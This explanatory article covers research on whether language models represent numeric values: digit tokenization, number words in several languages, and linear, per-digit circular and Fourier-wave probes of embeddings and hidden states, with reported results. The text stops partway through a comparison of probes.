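# Testing whether language models represent numbers, in English and in other languages

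## Numbers, numerals and how a language model reads them

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates which text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. The text these models process often contains numbers, such as prices, dates, drug doses and test scores. Researchers want to know whether anything inside a model that has just processed "1729" corresponds to a quantity between 1728 and 1730, and whether the model answers questions about that quantity correctly.

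Numeracy is the ability to read, compare, convert and calculate with numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of the field, treats numeracy as the literacy of numbers and leaves abstract reasoning and proof to mathematics. Some language models have done well on competition mathematics problems and still made numeracy errors, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9.

A number is a quantity, however people write it. A numeral is its written form in digits, such as 1729, and a number word is its spelled-out form in a language, such as "one thousand seven hundred and twenty-nine". Not all papers use these terms the same way. *Numeracy for Language Models* (Spithourakis and Riedel, 2018) takes the distinction between number and numeral from psychologists who study arithmetic, while *Probing for Multilingual Numerical Understanding in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Johnson,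 Mak and colleagues, 2020) reserves "numbers" for the spelled-out forms.

### Where the question came from

A language model should give a higher probability to "I eat an apple" than to the less plausible "An apple eats me". Spithourakis and Riedel argued that, in the same way, a numerate model should give a higher probability to the claim that John is 1.75 metres tall than to the claim that he is 999.999 metres tall.

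The models of the time had difficulty with this because they worked from a fixed vocabulary, a list of the most frequent words in the training text, and replaced everything else with one symbol, "UNK", for unknown. Such a list leaves out numerals far more often than words. In the hospital records that Spithourakis and Riedel used, numerals made up 4.3% of the running text but more than 40% of the distinct items. Two different readings of a patient's heart volume became the same symbol if neither was on the list, and so did any absurd value.

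Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about the next item as the number of sides on a fair die that would leave one equally unsure. An ordinary model scored about 12 on the numerals in the hospital records, but much of that low score came from assigning high probability to the unknown symbol. When Spithourakis and Riedel spread that symbol's probability evenly over all the numerals it stood for, the perplexity rose to about 58,000. Predicting first whether the next item was a word or a numeral, and then which one, brought it down to 496. Writing the numeral digit by digit gave 263, and drawing its value from a smooth probability curve over the number line gave 226.

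The last two changed places on scientific papers, with 520 for digits and 683 for the curve. One likely reason is that scientific prose contains many numerals that work as labels. For example, NGC 6334 is an entry in a catalogue of astronomical objects, and it has no special closeness to NGC 6335. A test that takes its numerals from real text may therefore include some that don't express a size.

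### From 1729 to a vector

Later models got rid of the unknown symbol by working with pieces smaller than words. A component called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each of which the model handles as one unit. The tokenizer can represent any numeral, because it can always fall back on single digits, so the question is now where it splits the numeral.

The standard method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges whichever neighbouring pair is most common in a large sample of text. This works well for words but gives haphazard results for digits. Singh and Strouse (2024) showed in *Tokenization counts* that in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, 710 might get its own token while 711 did not. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), the older GPT-2 has single tokens for 819 of the numbers from 0 to 999, while Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 have single tokens for all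 1,000. Developers have since imposed rules on digits, two of which are in wide use. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) describe in *1,729 vs. १७२९* how several recent models apply them.

| Rule for digits | 1729 becomes | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three digits per token, from the left | 172 · 9 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Singh and Strouse |
| | | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Olmo 3 | Reddy and colleagues |
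| One digit per token | 1 · 7 · 2 · 9 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2 | Singh and Strouse |
| | | Qwen 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reddy and colleagues |

Anthropic does not publish the tokenizer of its Claude models, but it offers a service that estimates how many tokens a text contains. *Watermark Claims Under Test*, a 2026 audit, used these estimates to study how the tokenizer splits numbers. It followed the words "I ate" with the first digit of a long number, then with the first two digits, and so on up to forty. The count went up at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and every third digit after that. The counts do not reveal the token boundaries themselves, but they are what a tokenizer would produce if it grouped digits in threes from the left.

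When digits are grouped from the left, a token's value depends on how many digits follow it. The token 172 stands for 172 tens in 1729, 172 hundreds in 17293 and 172 thousands in 172934. A comma changes the grouping, so 1,729 is split into 1, a comma and 729, and the last group always counts units. With one digit per token, the model receives each digit separately, and the number of tokens gives the numeral's length. Going from 99 to 100 adds a token in Qwen and Gemma but none in Llama 3, according to the counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026). The way numerals are split into tokens affects how accurately models calculate.

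The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of values (a vector), in a table. Spithourakis and Riedel write the table as a matrix *E* with one column per token, and the embedding as *e* = *Ew*, where *w* is all zeros except for a single 1 that picks out the token's column. Training fills in the columns from the contexts in which each token appears, and no built-in rule puts 172 next to 173. In *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) ask how often 153 would have to appear in the training text before a model could learn how it differs from 154. Experiments are needed to show whether embeddings nevertheless come to reflect the size of numbers.

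The embeddings go through a stack of layers, 32 in Mistral-7B. Each layer gives every token a new vector, its hidden state, which mixes in information from the tokens before it. These models read from left to right, so the hidden state at "172" cannot reflect the 9 that follows. The model could have put together 172 × 10 + 9 only at the last token, once it had read the whole numeral. For this reason, *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) looks for a numeral's value in the hidden state of its last token.

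### What numeracy includes

Ni divides numeracy into a representational part and a procedural part. The representational part consists of order (1729 comes after 1728), magnitude (how big 1729 is) and recognising the same value in different notations, such as 0.5, ½, 5 × 10⁻¹ and 50%. The procedural part is calculation, including with numerals longer than any in the training data.

A model can have some of these abilities and lack others. Yuchi and colleagues found that language models compared two numerals in the same notation without error. But when only one numeral was in scientific notation, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", seven models with seven to eight billion parameters (the values adjusted during training) answered 50% to 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

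Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on a large set of elementary tasks, and all three did better on the representational tasks than on the procedural ones. The average gap was about 19 percentage points on numerals of familiar length and 27 on longer ones. Part of that gap may come from the choice of tasks, since counting the digits of a numeral is easier than multiplying two numerals.

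### Looking inside and asking

Researchers test these abilities in two ways. The first is to train a probe: a small model that predicts some property of the input from the large model's embeddings or hidden states. The large model stays frozen, and only the probe learns. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to work from 2015 on the grammatical and semantic properties of words. In the simplest version, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes as

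ŷ = *g*(*W h* + *b*),

*h* is the hidden state, *W* and *b* are the values the probe learns, and ŷ is its prediction. For a yes-or-no property, such as "the first number is larger", *g* turns the result into a probability. For a number's value, *g* can be left out, and ŷ is then a weighted sum of the entries of *h*.

If such a probe predicts well on cases outside its training set, the hidden state contains the information in a form that is easy to extract. If it predicts badly, the information may be missing, or the probe may be too simple to extract it. A good score does not show whether the large model uses that information.

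The other way is to ask the model the question in words and score its answer. This works with any model that accepts text, including commercial ones whose hidden states outsiders cannot see. It also tests what most users care about. But a wrong answer shows little about its cause, because the model may have misread the numeral, or read it correctly and made a mistake afterwards.

Yuchi and colleagues tested models on the same comparisons across notations in two ways, by probing their hidden states and by asking them directly. A probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B picked the larger number 98.9% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 70% of the time. For Mistral-7B the figures were 96.4% and 50%. OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 answered 94.2% correctly, but its hidden states were not available to probe. The comparison somewhat favored the probe, which had been trained on that task,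 while the models got only one worked example. Still, Mistral-7B's hidden states contained information about which number was larger that its answers did not reflect, so either test alone would have been misleading.

### Ninety-seven in five languages

The examples so far have been digits as printed in English. Languages also differ in how they build number words. Comrie's *Numeral Bases*, written for WALS, an online atlas of language structures, defines the base of a number system as the value *n* in the pattern *xn* + *y*. Mandarin has base ten, and its word for 26 is literally "two-ten-six". The chapter classes 125 of 196 languages as decimal, 20 as purely vigesimal (base twenty) and 22 as a mixture of the two.

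| Language | Number word | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| English | ninety-seven | 90 + 7 |
| German | siebenundneunzig | 7 + 90 |
| French | quatre-vingt-dix-sept | 4 × 20 + 10 + 7 |
| Danish | syvoghalvfems | 7 + 4½ × 20 |
| Japanese | kyū-jū-nana | 9 × 10 + 7 |

Japanese number words are the most regular. As *Intransparent German number words complicate transcoding* explains, a child learns the names of one to nine and of the multipliers, then forms the rest by rule, in the same order as the digits. German puts the unit before the ten, as English once did in "four and twenty" (*LastWords*, 2026).

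French counts by tens through the sixties and then by twenties. After *quatre-vingt* (four-twenty), 96 ends in one word, *seize* (sixteen), but 97 ends in two words, *dix-sept* (ten-seven). Because of this irregularity, a program described in *Arithmetics-Based Decomposition of Numeral Words* (2023) wrongly split the *dix* from the *neuf* in the word for 99 instead of keeping 19 together. In *When Numbers Whisper Their Names*, Janssen, Knops and colleagues (2026) also found traces of the base-twenty words in how sixty French speakers compared two-digit numerals, even with no number words on the screen.

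Garczyński (2014) explains the history of *halvfems*, the Danish word for ninety, in *A Short Research in Danish Cardinal and Ordinal Numerals on Indo-European Background*. The word is short for *halvfemsindstyve*. The first part of the long form means "half fifth", an old expression for four and a half, *sinde* means "times" and *tyve* is twenty. Dictionaries began to list the short form in 1860. It leaves out the twenty and keeps only a half and a trace of five, and a learner can't work out ninety from those parts alone.

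The psychology paper *Number transcoding in bilinguals* uses two terms for these differences. Transparency of power is how closely the number words follow the tens and units of the digits, and transparency of order is whether they come in the same sequence. Of the four languages other than English, Japanese has both, German has only transparency of power, French has only transparency of order, and Danish has neither.

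Digits also vary by numeral script, the set of ten digit characters belonging to a writing system. English uses the Hindu-Arabic digits 0 to 9, while in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, 1729 is written १७२९. The number format, the convention for decimal marks and for grouping digits, varies as well. In Britain, 1.729 means a little under two, but in much of Europe and Latin America, where the point separates thousands, it can mean one thousand seven hundred and twenty-nine. Reddy and colleagues found that changing only the script or format of the numbers in a sum generally made models less accurate.

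## Training a probe to recover a number's value

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Llama 3's embeddings reflect the size of the numbers from 0 to 999. The model has a single token for each number, so the researcher can copy 1,000 vectors out of its embedding table. The researcher trains a probe on 800 of the numbers, chosen at random, and then uses the probe to estimate each of the other 200 from that number's vector alone.

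### Fitting the probe and judging its error

The simplest probe for this job is a linear regression, the weighted sum described earlier, with the number's vector as *h*:

ŷ = *w* · *h* + *b*

Fitting the probe means finding the weights *w* and the constant *b* that make the sum of squared errors over the training numbers as small as possible:

Σ (*y*ᵢ − *w* · *h*ᵢ − *b*)²

where *y*ᵢ is the true value of the *i*-th number.

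A good fit to the training numbers doesn't show that the embeddings encode value. The vectors of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, so the probe has 4,096 weights to adjust and only 800 values to match. It could match them all exactly even if the embeddings were replaced with random vectors, so the probe has to be tested on the held-out numbers. Many researchers also use ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ‖*w*‖² to the sum above. The penalty favours small weights, and a larger λ makes it stronger.

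The usual score on the held-out numbers is the root mean squared error (RMSE):

RMSE = √( (1/*n*) Σ (ŷᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² )

Root-mean-square error is in the same units as the numbers, and one large miss can raise it more than several small ones. A useful baseline for a reported error is the error from always guessing the mean. For the *N* whole numbers from 0 to *N* − 1, that error is √((*N*² − 1)/12), which comes to 28.9 for 0 to 99, 288.7 for 0 to 999 and 2,886.8 for 0 to 9,999.

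A probe with an error near 289 on the numbers up to 999 has therefore learned nothing useful. A probe with an error of 29 has removed 99% of the squared error, which researchers report as an *R*² of 0.99. Even so, its estimates are typically off by about 29, so it would often get the order of 510 and 530 wrong.

Researchers also run the whole procedure on random vectors, which are unrelated to the numbers. The held-out error should then be near 289, and a much lower figure would mean that information about the held-out numbers had leaked into the training. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) ran this check on models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, and a second check in which they assigned the real embeddings to the wrong numbers. They measured the share of numbers that their probes recovered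 exactly after rounding, which was zero in both checks. They also split the numbers into 20 groups and held out each group in turn, so that they tested every number once.

### The experiments of 2019

The pattern comes from Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* They had noticed that NAQANet, then the best model on the DROP reading-comprehension benchmark, was unexpectedly good at questions such as which of two countries exported more. Nobody had taught it the values of numbers directly, so they looked for the source of this ability in the vectors it used.

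They set three tasks. In the decoding task, the probe estimates a number's value from its vector, as above. In the addition task, it receives the vectors of two numbers and estimates their sum. In the list maximum task, it receives the vectors of five numbers and picks the largest. For each task they shuffled a range of integers, trained on 80% of them and tested on the remaining 20%. They averaged the results over five shuffles, using the same five shuffles for every kind of vector.

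The vectors came from several sources. Word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. ELMo and BERT, the newest models at the time, compute vectors from single characters and word pieces, respectively. Wallace and colleagues also tested random vectors and a small network that reads a numeral character by character. They left one version of the network at its random starting values and trained another together with the probe.

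| Vectors | List maximum, 0–99 | 0–999 | 0–9,999 | Decoding error (RMSE), 0–99 | 0–999 | 0–9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16% | 23% | 21% | 29.9 | 292.9 | 2,882.6 |
| Word2vec | 90% | 78% | 71% | 2.3 | 18.8 | 333.5 |
| GloVe | 90% | 78% | 72% | 2.2 | 13.8 | 174.2 |
| ELMo | 98% | 88% | 76% | 2.4 | 13.5 | 62.2 |
| BERT | 95% | 62% | 52% | 3.2 | 29.0 | 431.8 |
| Character network, untrained | 97% | 87% | 84% | 2.6 | 9.7 | 44.4 |
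| Character network, trained | 97% | 93% | 88% | 2.5 | 4.9 | 11.6 |

Probes trained on random vectors had almost exactly the same errors as always guessing the mean, and probes trained on vectors from any of the trained models did far better. BERT's were the worst of these. On numbers up to 9,999, the probe using BERT's vectors picked the largest number in a list only 52% of the time, where chance is 20%. The lists were deliberately hard, with numbers clustered around a single value and typically about 10 away from it at this range. The other models' vectors were tested on equally hard lists, so the difficulty doesn't explain why BERT did worse. Wallace and colleagues suspected the cause was how BERT splits numerals into word pieces, because two numerals of similar value can be split very differently.

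The ranking was similar for addition. For numbers up to 999, the error was 16.5 with GloVe and 67.8 with BERT, against 410 with random vectors. The probes also worked on floats and negative numbers, though the BERT probe again did poorly on floats.

The untrained character network makes these results harder to interpret. For numbers up to 999, its error was lower than that of any vectors learned from text. Its vectors still depended on which digits the numeral had and where, and the three-layer probe that Wallace and colleagues mostly used could learn the value of each digit. Beating random vectors therefore shows that a number's value can be recovered from its vector, but not that the value was learned from text. The evidence is stronger for GloVe, which has no access to spelling and could only have learned the sizes from text.

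A bad score can also result from the probe itself. Wallace and colleagues tried using the logarithm of the number as its vector, which practically put the answer in the input. For numbers up to 9,999, the error was still 275.5, worse than with GloVe. With a linear regression instead of the three-layer network, the errors for numbers up to 999 rose to 23.3 for GloVe and 64.4 for BERT.

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings*, mainly measured how similar the vectors of different numbers were. In one set of GloVe vectors, a number was closer to the next number than to a very distant one 84% of the time, but closer to the next number than to the one after it (for example, 3 was closer to 4 than to 5) only 63% of the time. Chance is 50% for both. The next number was the closest of all only 18% of the time. The vectors did worse at matching "3" with "three",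 and most sets were no better than random.

Naik and colleagues also looked at which words follow numbers in Wikipedia and news text. Numbers up to ten often came before "percent" and the names of months, and larger ones before words such as "census" and "election". Word vectors may come to reflect a number's rough size through differences like these.

Naik and colleagues concluded that the vectors were inadequate for numbers, while Wallace and colleagues found a surprising degree of numeracy in much the same vectors. Much of the difference comes from their methods. A similarity score uses all 300 or so entries of a vector in a fixed way, but a probe can give more weight to the few that vary with the number's size. Naik and colleagues also estimated values by averaging over a number's nearest neighbours, with a fifth of the numbers held out, and got *R*² scores between 0.41 and 0.83 for the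 ready-made vectors.

### Numbers outside the training range

All of these tests measured interpolation, because the held-out numbers lay among the training numbers. Wallace and colleagues also tested extrapolation. They trained probes on 80% of the integers from −500 to 500 and then tested them on values from −2,000 to 2,000. The estimates were good within the training range and useless outside it. Outside the range, estimates from BERT's vectors mostly stayed near the highest training value, and those from word2vec's fell as the true number rose. In the list task, a probe trained on numbers up to 150 and tested on 151 to 160 scored 19% with GloVe, which is chance, and 65% with ELMo.

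NAQANet had the same weakness. Wallace and colleagues took DROP questions such as "How many yards was the longest field goal?" and added the same amount to every number in the paragraph, or multiplied every number by the same factor, so that the longest kick stayed the longest. They altered only the vectors the model received, not the text, so the reference answers stayed valid. The model scored 67.7 out of 100 with the original numbers. Its score fell to 64.1 when they added a number from 1 to 20, to 40.4 when they added between 21 and 100, and to 32.0 when they multiplied by 11 or more. After they included paragraphs with altered numbers in the training data, the score on larger numbers doubled.

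The vectors of large numbers do contain information about size. When the training numbers ran up to 9,999, the probe's error with GloVe was 174, about 6% of the error of guessing the mean. The probe that failed beyond 500 had not been trained on numbers that large, and its failure shows that a probe cannot learn the scale from small numbers and extend it to larger ones.

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 2.5-32B how many words a list contained, and trained linear probes to recover the count from its hidden state just before it answered. The model has to work out this number, since it does not appear in the text. Probes trained on lists of 3 to 10 words estimated about 9.9 for every list of 11 to 15 words. But probes trained on every length except one recovered the missing length more than 70% of the time when it was 11,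 12, 13 or 14. The hidden states therefore did differ between 11 and 14 words, but not along the direction that the first probes had learned from the short lists.

A probe's score therefore applies to the range it trained on, and a claim that a model "represents numbers" needs that range attached.

### Choosing what to predict and where to look

Most of the 2019 work used isolated numerals from a narrow range and trained probes to predict their raw value. Researchers now usually probe the hidden states of large models, which requires several choices that Wallace and colleagues could mostly avoid.

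**Raw or logarithmic target.** Recent studies cover numbers from two digits to nine or ten, and squared errors on raw values work badly there. Missing 5,000,000,000 by 1% gives a squared error of 2.5 × 10¹⁵, while estimating 50 as 100 gives 2,500, so the fit would ignore the small numbers. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, therefore trained their probes to predict log magnitude, and Yuchi and colleagues did the same. For a number *x*, the fit minimises

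Σ (log₂ *x*ᵢ − *w* · *h*ᵢ − *b*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

An error of 1 on this scale means the estimate is off by a factor of two, whatever the size of the number. Yuchi and colleagues convert the median error *e* to a percentage using 2ᵉ − 1. In Mistral-7B the median error was about 0.033, or 2.3%.

When numbers span such a wide range, a probe's estimates can correlate highly with the true values and still have large errors. If each length from two to nine digits is equally common, the numbers' base-2 logarithms have a standard deviation of about 7.7. A probe with an *R*² of 0.998 can still have a root mean squared error of 0.34 on that scale, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.27 in the number itself. Zhu and colleagues reported very high correlations in every layer of the Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B, but fewer than half of the estimates in any layer were within 1% of the true value.

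The word "linearly" in their title describes the probe, not the scale, because the probe was trained to predict a number's logarithm. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) measured the distances between the hidden states of different numbers. Log magnitude accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation in those distances, and the number of digits for 8% to 15%. The paper argues that linear probes do well because the scale inside the model is curved overall but nearly straight over short stretches. If so, the curve may also help explain why the probes make errors on numbers outside their training range.

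When a numeral spans several tokens, researchers usually train the probe on the hidden state at the last one. In models that take one digit per token, Zhu and colleagues found that the hidden state at the 3 of 1234 reflected 123. They could also recover a number's value at any later token in the question. However, one hidden state can hold only a limited amount. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tried to recover every three-digit piece of a long numeral from its last token in a small Llama 3 model. They recovered the piece just before the last token 99% of the time, but accuracy dropped quickly for numerals longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth piece back.

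**Which layer.** Researchers usually train a separate probe on each layer. Zhu and colleagues found that, at the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the probe's estimates depended almost entirely on how many digits the number had. The estimates were nearly perfect at layer 10 and noisier by layer 30. Štefánik and colleagues used a different kind of probe and also found it hardest to recover numbers from the first and last layers.

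Picking the best of 32 layers by its test score would overstate the result. Yuchi and colleagues chose the layer using separate validation data, then scored it on the test data. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) instead shows the results for all layers, next to those of probes trained on shuffled values. That comparison was needed because each probe had only 4,500 training examples for its 4,096 weights and could overfit. The last number in a sequence became harder to recover in later layers, and the comparison shows how much of the remaining score is not due to overfitting.

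**Isolated numerals or sentences.** *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) points out that a 2% rise and a 2% fall in a share price involve the same number but mean different things to an investor. The word vector for "2" is the same in both sentences, but the hidden state can differ. Testing numerals in sentences is closer to how people use models, and usually harder. Yuchi and colleagues got their 2.3% error on questions with a fixed wording. On numerals from scientific papers, the median error was 19.06% and *R*² fell to 0.51. They suspect that numbers with different roles in a text, such as measurements and labels, occupy different parts of the hidden state, which a single linear probe can't cover.

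Štefánik and colleagues trained some probes on about 700,000 passages on subjects such as medicine and cooking, and other probes on artificial arithmetic prompts. The probes trained on passages also worked on the arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic did poorly on the passages. A probe meant for ordinary text should therefore be trained on ordinary text.

When the numbers appear in sentences, it matters whether the researcher holds out numbers or only sentences. Zhu and colleagues generated 1,000 addition questions for each length of number, but there are only 90 two-digit numbers. If a researcher splits such a set by question, nearly every two-digit number in the test questions will also occur in the training questions, and the probe may score well by memorizing them. Štefánik and colleagues avoided this by using different numbers, as well as different passages, in the training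 and test sets.

Kadlčík and colleagues used a probe built on sine and cosine waves. It recovered the numbers from 0 to 999 almost without error in most of the models they tested, while a linear probe did much worse.

### Recovering a number before the model writes it

A probe can also look for a number that the model has not written yet. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave models a series of numbers ending in a comma and tried to recover the number each model would write next. Their main tests used Llama-2-7B, an older model that writes one digit per token. After writing 172, such a model could still stop, continue to 1729 or add a decimal point, so it was not obvious that its hidden states would already contain the size of the number.

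Piskorz and colleagues trained the probe to predict the model's own answer, whether or not it was a good forecast. They had the model continue each series 100 times and took the mean and median of its answers. They also recorded the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. The probe's input was the hidden states at the final comma from the last eight layers, joined into one vector of 32,768 entries. They used 80% of the series for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

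One part of the probe picks the order of magnitude of a number *y*, *m* = ⌊log₁₀|*y*|⌋, and the other estimates *y* / 10ᵐ. For 1729, *m* is 3 and the scaled value is 1.729. The first part was right more than 90% of the time on series of very different sizes. On values between −1 and 1, the whole probe predicted the greedy answer with a mean squared error of 0.015. An ordinary network with one hidden layer had an error of 0.0255, which rose to 0.040 when it was trained on a logarithmic target, so a logarithmic target does not always help.

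Random vectors would be too easy a baseline here, because the next value can be guessed fairly well from the series itself. Guessing the average of the series gave an error of 0.065, and repeating its last value gave 0.109. The probe's error was clearly lower than both. The probe may still have done some forecasting itself, using traces of the series in the hidden states, and these simple guesses cannot rule that out.

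A probe recovered one estimate in 0.034 seconds, while the model took 1.59 seconds to write a single answer. But each model needs its own probe, and the probes did not always work as well on new data. Piskorz and colleagues trained further probes to estimate the range that would contain 90% of a model's answers, and tested them on real series such as airline passenger numbers. The ranges contained 88.5% of the answers for probes trained on other series from the same collections, 82.1% for probes trained on different collections, and 67.7% for probes trained only on artificial series.

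## Choosing the shape of the probe: a line, separate digits or waves

A linear probe estimates a number from a weighted sum of a vector's entries, so it can succeed only if the vectors lie along some straight line in order of the numbers they represent. A model could encode numbers exactly in another way. The tip of a clock's hour hand shows the exact hour, but no straight line across the dial puts the twelve hours in order. The tip's height, for instance, rises from six to twelve and then falls again. A linear probe trained on the tip's coordinates would estimate the hour badly, and a researcher who tried no other probe might wrongly conclude that the coordinates contain little information about the hour.

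Researchers have proposed three shapes for how models encode numbers: a line for the value, a separate circle for each digit, and waves of several periods. Each shape needs its own probe, and different probes have led to different conclusions about the same models.

### The value along a line

Zhu and colleagues took the success of their linear probes as evidence that log magnitude increases steadily along one direction of the hidden state. For 47, the weighted sum *w* · *h* + *b* should then be log₂ 47, or about 5.55. Two further checks supported this. First, they trained probes to predict a random number, drawn for each addition question, that had as many digits as the two numbers being added but did not appear in the text. These probes could at best learn the number's length, and their errors were always larger than those of probes for the real numbers. Second, they replaced the weighted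 sum with a small network that could also fit curves. It did no better, so they concluded that the encoding was linear or close to it.

The high correlation alone is weak evidence, though. If each length from two to ten digits is equally common, an estimate based only on the number of digits would reach an *R*² of about 0.99. Yuchi and colleagues found stronger evidence by training one linear probe on ordinary and scientific notation together, which reached an *R*² above 0.998. Numerals such as 580 and 5.8 × 10² differ in length and final digit, so the probe must have found something closer to size itself, at least in questions with a fixed wording.

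Most of the estimates that Zhu and colleagues obtained were off by more than 1%, which for 1,729 means an error of more than 17. Yet Mistral-7B answered most of their four-digit additions correctly, which would be impossible with such rough values alone. The results from the network that could follow curves don't rule out a more exact encoding, because that network also had to output a single logarithm and had to learn any complicated pattern from 7,200 training questions.

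### A circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes that models make in addition. When asked for 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, models are more likely to give a wrong answer such as 633 or 823, where only the hundreds or tens digit is wrong, than a near miss such as 831 or 834. We would expect near misses if models worked with a slightly imprecise value. When Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100.

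They also asked the model for the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit. If the model represented numbers on a line, a gap of several hundred should be much easier to detect than a gap of a few units. But the model was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed.

Levy and Geva therefore proposed that the hidden state contains a separate circle for each decimal digit. A digit *t* sits at the point

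(cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10))

which puts neighbouring digits 36° apart and 9 next to 0. For 47, the tens digit is at 144° and the units digit at 252°. The probe for each digit consists of two weighted sums of the hidden state, one for each coordinate. Dividing the resulting angle by 36° and rounding gives the digit.

They trained these probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000, tested them on 200 others, and counted an answer as right only if every digit was right. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, accuracy was 91% for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral-7B. They then repeated the experiment with the same numbers written in other bases. Accuracy was typically below 20%, although it was higher in base 5. With the whole value on one circle, which amounts to base 2,000, accuracy was under 1%.

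The failure in base 2,000 shows little, because neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18° apart, so a small error in the angle gives the wrong number. Bases 9 and 11 are a fairer comparison because they need about the same precision as base 10. The probes failed there too, so the hidden states must contain something specifically decimal. The tokenizer can't be the whole reason, because although Mistral-7B receives one digit at a time, Llama 3 receives 47 as a single token.

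Testing on held-out numbers is in one respect easier for a digit probe than for a linear probe. Even if 47 is held out, about 180 of the training numbers also end in 7, so the digit probe is trained on many examples of that digit, whereas a linear probe has to estimate a value that was not in its training data.

Levy and Geva suggest that representing numbers as separate digits protects a model against noise. A 1% error in a value of 120 could change it to 121, but a 1% error in each digit would be too small to change any of them.

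### Waves of several periods

The third proposal came from looking for any repeating pattern in the embeddings, whatever its period. A Fourier transform measures how strongly a set of values rises and falls with each possible period. For the embeddings *e*(*n*) of the numbers from 0 to *N* − 1, the strength at period *T* is

(1/*N*) ( ‖Σ *e*(*n*) cos(2π*n*/*T*)‖² + ‖Σ *e*(*n*) sin(2π*n*/*T*)‖² )

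Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, calculated this for the numbers from 0 to 520 in an older OpenAI model, GPT-2-XL. The strength had sharp peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave of period 10 follows the last digit. On whole numbers, waves of period 2.5 and 5 both repeat every five numbers. Other pre-trained models had similar peaks. When they trained the same network from a random start on addition problems only, no peaks appeared, so the waves in the original model came from its training on ordinary text.

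Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-J's hidden states after the first layer they found periods of 2, 5 and 10, along with a roughly straight trend from 0 to 99 that broke off sharply at 100. They combined the trend and the waves in one formula. For a number *a*,

*h* ≈ *C* · *B*(*a*)

where *B*(*a*) is a list made up of *a* itself and then cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for each period *T*, and *C* is a matrix fitted to the data. A single wave together with a steady trend traces a spiral, so they call the shape a helix. They used periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten.

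For example, on a circle with period 10, the number 47 is 4.7 turns from zero. The four full turns end back at the starting point, so 47 sits at the remaining 0.7 of a turn, or 252°. The other periods work the same way.

| Period | Angle of 47 | Cosine and sine | Remainder | Angle between neighbouring remainders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | −1.000, 0.000 | 1 | 180° |
| 5 | 144° | −0.809, 0.588 | 2 | 72° |
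| 10 | 252° | −0.309, −0.951 | 7 | 36° |
| 100 | 169.2° | −0.982, 0.187 | 47 | 3.6° |

The nine entries of *B*(47) are 47 and the eight cosines and sines, and *C* maps them to the 4,096 entries of the hidden state. To read the number back, a researcher approximately inverts *C*, converts each cosine and sine pair into an angle, and divides the angle by the spacing in the last column. Without noise, the wave of period 100 would be enough alone, because 169.2 / 3.6 = 47.

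Suppose instead that every angle comes out 10° too large. The wave of period 100 now gives 179.2 / 3.6 = 49.8 instead of 47. The wave of period 10 gives 262 / 36 = 7.3, which still rounds to 7, so the number must end in 7. The closest such number to 49.8 is 47. The waves of periods 5 and 2 confirm the last digit. The number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so it ends in 2 or 7, and since it's odd, it must end in 7.

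The slow wave therefore only needs to be accurate to within about five. But 147, 247 and 347 have the same four angles as 47, so for numbers up to 999 the hundreds digit has to come from something else. The straight trend could supply it even if its estimates were off by 40.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use waves because a purely linear sum would be less accurate. They compare this to people adding with decimal digits instead of a slide rule.

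### Comparing the probes on the same models

Kadlčík and colleagues compared four probes on the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. Two were regressions, one on the value and one on its logarithm. The other two give every candidate number *n* a score and pick the highest:

score(*n*) = (*U* *s*ₙ) · (*V* *h*)

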